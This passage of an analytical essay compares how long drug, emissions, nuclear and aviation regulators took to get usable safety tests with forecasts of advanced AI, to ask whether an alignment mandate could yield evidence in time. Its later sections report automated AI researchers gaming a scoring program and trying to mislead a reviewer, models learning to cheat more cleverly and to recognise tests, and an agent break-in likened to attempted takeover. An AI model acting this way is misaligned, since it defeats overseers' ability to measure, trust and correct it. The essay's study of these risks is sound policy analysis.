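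Other start dates would shift the figures further. The AEC adopted its demand for "abundant" emergency cooling on 20 February 1971 and published numerical limits a little over four months later. Counting from February, the nuclear regulators were quicker than the EPA. But the AEC had said that the February criteria were "not yet complete", as the D.C. Circuit noted, so the limits partly finished work it had already begun. Starting the drug count with the 1938 safety law would lengthen the wait for the first usable test of effectiveness to 32 years.

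The original dates are still the right ones for judging what a mandate can bring about. A legislator voting on an AI law cannot know when regulators will notice that they lack a test, and the years before they notice are part of the wait.

### Methods and countable failures

In the two fields with the shortest lags, researchers already had a method when the law passed. Engineers had recorded Los Angeles traffic and run cars on rollers. Doctors had been running randomised trials since the 1940s, and the FDA later took over testing standards that the American Medical Association and the compilers of drug reference books had kept voluntarily. Nuclear and aviation regulators had no comparable method and took about seventeen and twelve years, respectively.

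A method alone is not enough. The FDA had one and still took more than seven years to write it into a rule. Congress had set the FDA no deadline, whereas it gave the EPA 180 days. But a deadline works only if the agency has the knowledge it needs. In 1990 Congress gave the EPA eighteen months to update the same exhaust test, but the agency lacked data on how Americans drove and took nearly six years. The agency and the product were the same both times, so the missing data are the most likely reason for the difference.

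The four fields fall into the same two pairs by how often failures happen. A car produces exhaust whenever it runs. In Hill's streptomycin trial, 18 of 107 patients died within six months, which was enough to show a difference between the treatments. Core melts and software failures in flight are far rarer. If each of 100 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting its core in a given year (invented figures), the industry would expect one melt a century, which is too few for any regulator to base a test on.

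Four cases are too few to show whether the method or the frequency of failures mattered more, especially since frequent failures are part of what makes a method possible. The drug record offers a little evidence, because controlled trials measured benefits well but were much worse at finding harms that were rare or slow to appear. The FDA's standard for benefits was settled by 1973, but the agency didn't get the power to require safety studies after approval until 2007. Frequent failures can also go unnoticed if nobody looks for them. For example, American drivers accelerated hard every day, but the EPA's test didn't cover such hard acceleration.

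The nuclear and aviation regulators acted before the science was ready. The AEC published temperature limits years before it could run a realistic experiment, and the FAA accepted records of how programmers worked because it could not calculate a failure rate. The missing science delayed both agencies and changed the kind of proof they asked for.

### Lawsuits and resistance

The drug makers' suit held up the FDA's rule from September 1969 to May 1970, about 8 of the 91 months before the first usable test. Another 37 months passed before the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling. Together these 45 months make up roughly a third of the lag to the settled standard, and none of that time was due to missing science. The Court observed that nobody in the case disputed that the rule expressed "well established principles of scientific investigation", and it dismissed one of the industry's arguments as another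 of its "tactics of delay and procrastination". The other two-thirds of the lag came before the lawsuit, while the FDA was working through thousands of old drugs without a written definition.

Car makers fought harder, but mostly over limits and deadlines, and the exhaust test stayed almost unchanged. By 1977, according to Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977*, companies had missed the standards, officials had moved the deadlines back, and court disputes had severely hampered enforcement of the Clean Air Act as a whole.

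The companies' statements about what was technically possible were not reliable either. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, describes an episode in California, where state law would make exhaust controls compulsory within a year of officials certifying that practical devices existed. In March 1964 the car companies told the state that they could not fit controls before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters from firms outside the car industry. In August the companies announced that they could fit controls to the 1966 models, using their own equipment.

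The fight over deadlines produced knowledge. Between 1972 and 1975 the EPA carried out technical assessments and held hearings to decide whether to suspend the limits. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes this as regulators creating information for themselves, car makers, their suppliers and consumer advocates. A company that asked for more time had to show what it had tried.

In the nuclear hearing of 1972–73, the two sides disagreed about physics, and neither had results from a full-sized test. The AEC was partly to blame, because it had moved money from its main safety experiment to the breeder reactor. Aviation had no comparable fight, because manufacturers helped to write DO-178. Yet the lag was over twelve years, and the industry still has no accepted way to measure the failure rate it was originally asked about. Litigation therefore explains part of the lags for drugs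 and cleaner cars, but very little of the nuclear and aviation lags.

### The power to refuse

All four regulators could refuse approval, so this power cannot explain why their lags differed. Its effect can be seen only by looking at a time when a regulator lacked it. Between 1938 and 1962, the FDA could not demand proof of effectiveness, and the advice on trial design that its scientists published in 1944 was not binding. In 1951, an expert estimated that almost half of clinical trials still had no control group.

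Having to make decisions also puts pressure on a regulator to define what evidence it will accept. The FDA defined a well-controlled study when it faced thousands of hearings that it could not hold. The AEC wrote numerical limits when doubts about emergency cooling threatened its licensing programme. Both agencies produced a test within a few years of needing one to get through their own work. A regulator that never has to approve or refuse anything can go longer without defining a test.

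The power may also be weaker in practice than in law. The FAA could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it had delegated so much of the checking that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA's interests reported "undue pressure" from management. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, reach a compatible conclusion from two rules that American car makers could not meet with existing technology, one on safety and one on emissions. They argue that how officials implement such a rule strongly affects which technologies follow.

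### What stayed in use meanwhile

None of the four regulators took all existing products off the market while it waited for a test. The FDA had let 9,457 drug applications take effect between 1938 and 1962, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on sale. Congress treated them all as approved. By 1969 there were also an estimated five identical or similar drugs for each one with an effective application, and companies had launched many of them without asking the FDA.

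Lutrexin, the drug in the Hynson case, entered the market in 1953. The FDA told the company that its studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims, but had to let the drug through because the law then covered only safety. Twenty years later, the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA should not have withdrawn the drug's approval without first giving the company a hearing.

The twenty reactors that Ralph Nader wanted to shut down kept running under the interim criteria. A district court had earlier refused to stop them, partly because the cost to utilities and the public would be "substantial". Airlines flew with software for several years before the FAA had any guidance on it. Car makers sold cars under interim limits while Congress and the EPA put off the final ones. *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, by the trade association MECA, reports that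 the car makers met the interim limits.

New drugs got less leniency because the FDA had to approve each one before it went on sale. Old products were harder to remove because patients, utilities and workers already depended on them.

The consequences of waiting varied with the product. Patients paid for medicines that did not work, and some presumably went without medicines that would have worked. The National Academy estimated that delaying the 1975 limits by a year would add little pollution. For reactors, no large pipe happened to break, but the size of the risk was unknown.

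### What regulators finally accepted

Drug and car regulators settled on measuring the outcome itself, in patients or at the tailpipe. The great advantage is that others can repeat the measurement. While the EPA was revising its exhaust test in the 1990s, car makers ran one series of air-conditioning tests at the wrong humidity. They retested six of the vehicles, then took four of those to a different laboratory to check that the results agreed. The weakness is that a measurement covers only the conditions in which it is made. Merck's early trials were too short to reveal the danger of Vioxx, and Volkswagen's engineers, who knew the test conditions, designed cars that fully controlled emissions only during the test.

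Nuclear regulators accepted a pessimistic calculation. They could not break the pipes of a working power station to see what happened, but they understood heat and water well enough to choose assumptions that would usually err on the safe side. This approach costs money, and it can also reduce safety, because engineers who prepare for an unrealistic accident may be less ready for a real one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged in the Federal Register (1988) that its required method did not accurately predict a real accident, and so might lead to "less than optimal" cooling systems and operating procedures. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria* later proposed changing the limits themselves to reflect more recent research.

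Aviation regulators accepted a record of good process because they could neither count software failures nor calculate them from physical laws. A process record is the hardest of these kinds of evidence to correct. An experimenter can show that a temperature calculation was wrong, and a longer trial can show that a drug is dangerous. The FAA has no similar way to measure whether 66 objectives are too many or too few, so it has to learn from incidents and accidents. That may be why the 2011 revision changed so little.

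### Where the AI laws fit so far

The evidence that AI laws require looks most like aviation's. The one completed European standard concerns quality management, California requires developers to follow frameworks they write themselves, and the Illinois auditors will check compliance. The EU also follows the older pattern in its treatment of existing products. It exempts most high-risk systems already on sale, and it postponed its requirements when the standards were late.

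By December 2026, thirty months after the EU adopted its AI Act, there was still no usable test for the accuracy of high-risk systems. This wait is five times the EPA's for car exhaust and about a third of the FDA's for drugs. The comparison with exhaust is fair for some of these systems because their failures are easy to count. If an auditor checked a random 1,000 decisions by a program that screens job applicants and found 80 mistakes, the error rate would be 8%, give or take about two percentage points. The auditor would still need an agreed definition of a mistake and a limit on how many are acceptable. The EU has not yet set either, and more research on measurement would not settle how many wrongly rejected applicants are too many.

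Frontier models are closer to reactors and flight software. The failures that lawmakers fear most are rare or have never happened, and no established method exists for estimating their probability. The natural fallback is a record of the development process, but in aviation that record was backed by the FAA's power to refuse to certify the whole aircraft. These laws lack such backing, and California's gives no official a comparable power over a model.

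Aviation inspectors could also trace each requirement to the code that implemented it. In machine learning that link is "statistical rather than deterministic", in the words of a European aviation report that Zietsman quotes. Developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line, so no particular part of the model corresponds to a particular requirement. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests its framework promised, but cannot trace a promise such as "the model will not evade oversight" to a part of the model that implements it.

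## How much time AI forecasts leave

Regulators need a test of alignment before a misaligned system can do irreversible harm. That point may come before a company offers the system to anyone outside the company.

A company can start using a new model internally as soon as training ends. Anthropic did so this year, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The models that sped up its research most were unreleased and finished training between July and October. A regulator who could act only at release could not have restricted their use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November that developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Under his proposal, regulators could then block internal use as well as release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar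 la IA de frontera*.

Most forecasters predict when AI will be able to do something, which is only a stand-in for the needed-by date. thezvi distinguishes the arrival of a capability from the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. A superhuman AI researcher that stayed inside a secure sandbox might do no lasting harm for years, while a less capable system that escaped might cause lasting harm sooner.

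### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The shortest recent forecasts rely heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

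The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices and drops to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It may drop because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the acceleration is not real.

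Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other doubts that METR raised. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Staff said that AI mostly assisted them and did little research entirely on its own. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this estimate very little weight because people had put little effort into their answers, and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

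Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The hidden case may be stronger than the public one, as thezvi reads the report to imply, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

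Anthropic's own threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build, not those it had. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure (Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes both documents). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a law required proof of alignment once such a threshold was crossed, the developer and the evaluator could disagree by months about when the duty began.

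### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, brought its forecasts forward. Its main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which would arrive roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think this will probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

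They first estimated that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is about 80% of a 90% increase. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

They then extended several trends. The trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good ideas and experiments, leads to a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. The trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and Anthropic employees' estimates of their own speed-up give mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's figure, has a median of February 2027.

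Most of these methods draw on data from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The group published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The METR report was the group's biggest reason for its new dates, and another report could move them back. The group also campaigns for a pause in frontier development, so it is not a disinterested forecaster.

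thezvi, who shares much of its alarm, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks a takeover by AI systems is possible within 6 to 12 months.

OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, but a company can set a target for reasons other than accuracy. Amodei wrote on 30 November that models could not yet build their successors without human help but might be able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

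In the same post he announced that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial slowdown, and delays of this size at one company would change them by weeks or months.

### Forecasts for 2032 and 2050

On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the estimate in late July was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second milestone is much harder to reach, partly because the system must control a robot that can assemble a model car.

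The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, answered 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist gave an 80% chance.

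The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they define the milestone differently. An AI system that was a superb machine-learning researcher but a mediocre trial lawyer would meet the AI Futures Project's definition but not the institute's. The narrower milestone is more relevant to the needed-by date, since a misaligned AI system that does research could pass its faults on to its successors even if it were poor at other work. Both surveys also came before METR's report, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

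### Nine minutes at Google

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the writer Ramez Naam, makes the strongest case for later dates. Forecasters often measure AI by the length of task it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Benchmark-based estimates suggest that the best models now complete tasks of many hours. Naam uses figures that Google and OpenAI have published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, AI completed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

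A gap of 33 times is only about five doublings. AI would close it in about 20 months if real-world task length doubled every four months, or in five years if it doubled once a year. Naam's other claim, that the gap is widening, therefore matters more. He finds that the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. His evidence covers only a few months at one company.

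Naam also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. He argues that part of it was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

The two sides are measuring different things, so both could be partly right. An assistant that reliably handles only nine-minute tasks could still speed up a laboratory if its researchers gave it thousands a day. But a superhuman researcher would have to handle long, messy projects by itself, and Naam's figures are direct evidence that AI is further from this than benchmarks suggest. He criticises Anthropic for withholding comparable data, which outsiders could use to test his argument against METR's.

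### Adding the old lags to January 2027

Suppose, generously, that a legislature adopted an alignment mandate on 1 January 2027. The table adds the lag from each of the four older fields to that date.

| If alignment took as long as | First usable test | Settled standard | Major correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | Mid-2027 | About 2031 | 2052 |
| Drugs | 2034 | 2037 | 2071 |
| Aviation software | 2039 | 2049 | 2068 |
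| Nuclear power | 2043 | 2046 | 2061 |

The next table sets these years against the forecasts and lists the fields whose lag would have ended in time.

| Forecast | Date | Usable test in time | Settled standard in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | Probably 2027 | Cars, if it arrives after June | None |
| AI researcher (OpenAI's target) | March 2028 | Cars | None |
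| "Weakly general AI" (Metaculus) | August 2028 | Cars | None |
| "First general AI system" (Metaculus) | October 2032 | Cars | Cars |
| AGI (superforecasters) | 2047 | All four | Cars, drugs, nuclear |
| AGI (experts) | 2050 | All four | All four |

Every lag to a major correction runs past all of these dates. Even if the experts' forecast is right, regulators would be relying on a standard whose worst mistake they had probably not yet found.

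If a usable alignment test instead took the four to six years that regulators needed once the missing test became a practical problem, it would arrive between late 2030 and early 2033. That would be too late for the forecasts of 2027 and 2028, around the same time as the forecast from the harder Metaculus question, and well before the forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

### The chance that the test comes first

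A rough calculation can include the uncertainty in both the lag and the arrival date, which single dates hide. For the lag, it treats the four historical waits for a usable test as equally likely. For the arrival date, it uses the forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August with a full range of dates. The update forecasts an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. This milestone comes before a superhuman researcher, so the dates are too early for that arrival. However, all three forecasters have since shortened their timelines, so the published dates are later than their current forecasts. The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

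Brendan Halstead's median is the middle one of the three. He gave a 10% chance of arrival by January 2027, 50% by January 2029 and 90% by January 2050. Spreading the probability evenly between those dates gives a 20% chance of arrival by mid-2027, when a test would exist if alignment went as quickly as car emissions. The test would then come first with a probability of 80%. The same method gives 39% for the drug lag, 30% for aviation and 22% for nuclear power. The average is

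¼ × (0.80 + 0.39 + 0.30 + 0.22) = 0.43.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Chance that the evidence comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Kokotajlo's arrival dates (median November 2027) | 17–24% |
| Lifland's arrival dates (median January 2030) | 53% |
| Lags counted from when the missing test became a problem | 45% |
| Car emissions left out | 30% |
| Mandate adopted a year later | 36% |
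| Settled standard required, not just a usable test | 27% |

The answer depends most on the arrival date. Kokotajlo and Lifland work in the same group and published in the same post, yet swapping one's dates for the other's changes the answer by about thirty percentage points. The experts' median of 2050 would give more than 50%, because all four usable tests would exist before then. The November forecasts would lower the answer towards the one in Kokotajlo's row, or below it.

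The important question about the lags is whether alignment could resemble car emissions, where engineers had a method ready. That case supplies 20 of the 43 percentage points. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, does not think researchers are "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, 30% is a better starting point than 43%. Without the car case, the exact length of the wait matters less. Going from the drug lag to the nuclear lag adds more than nine years but lowers the chance only from 39% to 22%, because Halstead thought the automated coder more likely than not to arrive before any of those tests.

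Even 30% may be too high, because spreading the probability evenly between 2029 and 2050 probably puts too much of it in the later years. A forecaster whose median is 2029 would normally consider 2031 more likely than 2049. The calculation also assumes that the lag and the arrival date are independent, but the AI systems that bring the arrival date closer might also help researchers develop the test.

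## Whether a mandate could produce alignment evidence in time

The estimates of 30% and 43% assume that an alignment test would take about as long to arrive as one of the older tests did. Supporters of a mandate think it would shorten the wait, because companies would pay for the science once they could not sell without it.

### Paying for proof

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws on the writing of Amy Kapczynski, a legal scholar who advised the project. She argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI systems are also poorly understood today, and their makers have little commercial reason to change that.

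A developer that invents a better alignment test keeps only part of the benefit, because rivals can copy the test and much of the safety benefit goes to the public. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024, an early draft) therefore treats such experiments as public goods, which companies tend to underfund. Licensing gives the developer a private reason to fund them. Suppose a licensed model would earn $500 million a month and a convincing test costs $100 million (invented figures). The developer comes out ahead if the test brings approval forward by more than six days.

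Carpenter and Ezell add a longer-term incentive not to cheat. A drug company earns most from its newest products, so it will soon need the regulator's approval again. AI developers replace their models every few months, which should make this incentive at least as strong for them.

The older industries support only part of the argument. Under pressure, car makers fitted catalysts and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) spent more on reactor safety research, but engineers in both industries already knew how to measure what the law regulated, and the 1962 drug law mostly spread an existing method.

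Aircraft manufacturers have had a great deal of money at stake since 1970, yet still nobody can measure whether flight software meets the FAA's limit on failures. One reason is that the problem is hard. Another may be that the FAA accepted records of good process in 1982, so companies no longer needed the measurement to sell aircraft. If so, a mandate creates demand for science only until the regulator accepts evidence that is easier to produce.

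### What an FDA for AI would approve

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI yet meets the conditions that make drug approval work. A drug is a single molecule, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients. But an AI model's risks can change when developers or customers train it further or connect it to new tools. A regulator that required a new licence after every change would soon have more applications than it could handle, while ignoring the changes would leave untested systems licensed.

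The AI Now Institute would avoid some of this difficulty by applying FDA-style approval to particular uses of AI, where officials can check that a product does what it is for. It sees "potentially intractable challenges" in approving general models this way, because nobody can list all their possible harms in advance. For general models, it suggests borrowing from financial regulation, with compulsory documentation as a minimum. Alignment is mainly a property of the general model, so an alignment mandate would apply approval regulation to the models the institute thinks it suits least.

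Financial regulators have also had trouble foreseeing harms. Before the 2008 crisis, officials ran stress tests on the financial system, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that none of the scenarios included a large enough fall in house prices.

The institute quotes two critics, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call AI licensing a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Their objection is strongest when there is no agreed test, because a licence would then certainly burden developers but might not improve safety.

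Carpenter and Ezell would have regulators start with lighter rules, such as reporting requirements, and learn from them how to write stricter ones. They note that drug approval took "the better part of a century" to evolve. This approach may suit ordinary AI risks, but it is far too slow if any of the forecasts for 2027 or 2028 is right.

### Refuse, license provisionally or let through

A regulator with an alignment mandate and no test would still have to do something with the first application.

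If the agency refused every applicant, developers would lose sales until the science was done, which would give them a strong incentive to fund research. However, they would not know what to research, because an agency without a test could not tell them what proof would be enough. Some might find it more profitable to lobby, move abroad or use the model only inside the company.

If it let the model through, as the American AI Security Act would after a missed deadline, the pressure would mostly disappear.

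The third choice is to license on interim criteria, as the AEC did with reactors in 1971. Engineers could set cautious limits because they usually knew which direction was more dangerous, and we know this for some limits on AI too. Whatever its dispositions, a model can do less harm if it has no internet connection, few permissions, short working sessions and a person who must approve its important actions. A regulator could impose these restrictions without knowing whether the model was aligned, and relax them as the evidence improved.

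Training is harder to regulate this way. Christiano (2026) warns in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models punished more severely for cheating sometimes respond by cheating more cleverly. A seemingly cautious rule that required harsher penalties might therefore make misbehaviour harder to detect.

Interim criteria would preserve some demand for alignment research, because a developer with better evidence could sell a model with fewer restrictions. But developers might never produce that evidence. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of 85 trials that companies had committed to run after the FDA approved their drugs in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. An interim licence that expired after a year would give developers a stronger reason to produce the evidence.

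### How much delay a legislature could remove

Much of the delay in settling a standard for drugs had nothing to do with science. The controlled trial existed throughout, and lawsuits took up about a third of the time. A legislature could set a deadline, let interim criteria take effect before the public comments on them, and stop courts from suspending those criteria during a lawsuit.

These measures would probably have given the United States a drug standard years earlier. They would do less for alignment, because nobody has a method that a rule could require. Similarly, Congress's 1990 deadline could not give the EPA the driving data it lacked.

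Suppose an alignment test needs six years of research, followed by two years of rule-writing and litigation (invented figures). If better laws halved the time for rule-writing and litigation, the wait would fall from eight years to seven. If AI tripled the speed of the research, the wait would fall to four years. If AI made the research ten times as fast, the wait would be 2.6 years, and faster research alone could not bring it below two. The case for a fast mandate therefore depends mainly on AI doing much of the research.

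### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of that idea in August in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and told them to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

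For each kind of misbehaviour, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another AI read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The researcher then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.

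The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

gap closed = (score − starting score) ÷ (1 − starting score).

A model that starts at 0.40 and reaches 0.85 closes 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 75% of the gap. The researchers had to improve scores on three to five tests at once, and the program combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n results and takes the nth root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would average 53% but have a geometric mean of zero, so researchers could not neglect any test.

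According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. The leading method for each kind also improved results on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, while six human proposals averaged 20%.

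That comparison favors the automated researchers, because their figure is the best of about 150 attempts, while the human figure of 20% is an average and the humans could not revise their ideas. Anthropic says that Claude's best method on deception beat the best human proposal by only 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest either. Still, an automated researcher costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

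In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. Both figures cover only the ten kinds of misbehaviour in the study.

### Repairing a fault and finding one

The study is good evidence that AI can quickly reduce faults that people already know how to measure. But a licensing authority needs to know whether a model has faults that nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that automated researchers have nothing to work towards when no test exists, and they chose these ten kinds of misbehaviour partly because public tests were available.

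Training against a test also weakens it as evidence. When the automated researchers improved a model on only one test, the gain did not carry over to other tests. Regulators would have to keep some tests secret from developers, much as one test was kept secret from the automated researchers in the study.

Speed also depended on short experiments. At 30 minutes each, with five running at a time, 150 training runs take 15 hours. If the fault appeared only during long tasks and each run took three days, the same search would take 90 days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability for this reason.

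A monitoring program also caught the AI researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases a researcher resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated the tests, and eight involved trying to mislead the reviewer, with some cases in more than one group. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But the monitor relied partly on the AI researchers' written reasoning, which may reveal less in later models. A study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, which is a concern if teams do the research.

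Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that AI systems doing alignment research could mislead regulators even if the systems are honest. Much alignment research depends on judgements that people often get wrong, such as what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a strong one. If these systems are trained on human approval, they learn to produce work that looks right to humans, and the remaining errors tend to be the ones humans miss.

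AI researchers built from the same model may also share blind spots. If each of three studies would miss a misaligned model 10% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would miss it 1 time in 1,000. If half of each study's misses came from one shared blind spot, all three would miss it about 1 time in 20. A regulator could not easily tell from three reassuring reports whether the studies shared a blind spot.

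According to Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's coauthors, argued in a June interview that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there was no compelling evidence they would keep working as systems went from human-level to superhuman. Paul Christiano, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, also expects people to depend on AI to check AI. He put his own centre's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

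Bowkis and colleagues accept that experts can check the answers to other research tasks, such as writing code or proving a theorem. Finding a fault is often such a task. If an automated auditor shows that a model lied about its work, a human can read the record and confirm it. AI could therefore help regulators find grounds for refusing a licence sooner than grounds for granting one.

### Learning from small failures

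Regulators corrected the older standards after disasters that people survived, but a misaligned AI system might leave no chance to do so. One reply is that smaller incidents can provide the same lessons first. Gailmard and colleagues propose requiring developers to report the most severe harms and letting them report lesser ones voluntarily. Christiano thinks July's break-in at Hugging Face followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or try to take full control.

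Anthropic's incidents show the value and the limits of this kind of learning. In September the company wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour involved, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These tests should catch a repeat of the same fault, but Anthropic learned it needed them only after the models had acted. A new test would come too late if a more capable model's first serious fault caused irreversible harm.

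A regulator also has to keep up with new models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and by late November it had released Astra 6.2, according to Zvi. A rule written for one model would have been out of date by the time it was finished, even if the regulator wrote it in four months, as fast as the AEC managed in 1971. A rule about the testing procedure would last longer, particularly if officials ran tests they had not published and replaced them often. They would also have to prevent models from recognising the tests.

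Evaluating alignment evidence requires expert staff. Gailmard and colleagues report that the American government's AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while a single Amazon investment in Anthropic was $4 billion. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies. An AI regulator without enough examiners would have to rely on documents, which would give developers more reason to hire people to write documents than to study alignment.

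### Moving the deadline

Governments or companies could instead delay the systems that need the test, but a delay seems unlikely unless they deliberately choose one. Christiano sees no evidence that progress will slow by itself within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

Dario Amodei has called for "an extra year or two", far longer than the delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic has announced for its next model.

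In three lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, Christiano argued for slowing AI development immediately, until companies and governments have the security and risk management to stop safely later. According to thezvi, Christiano called in a related interview for a pause until alignment and security are much better. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

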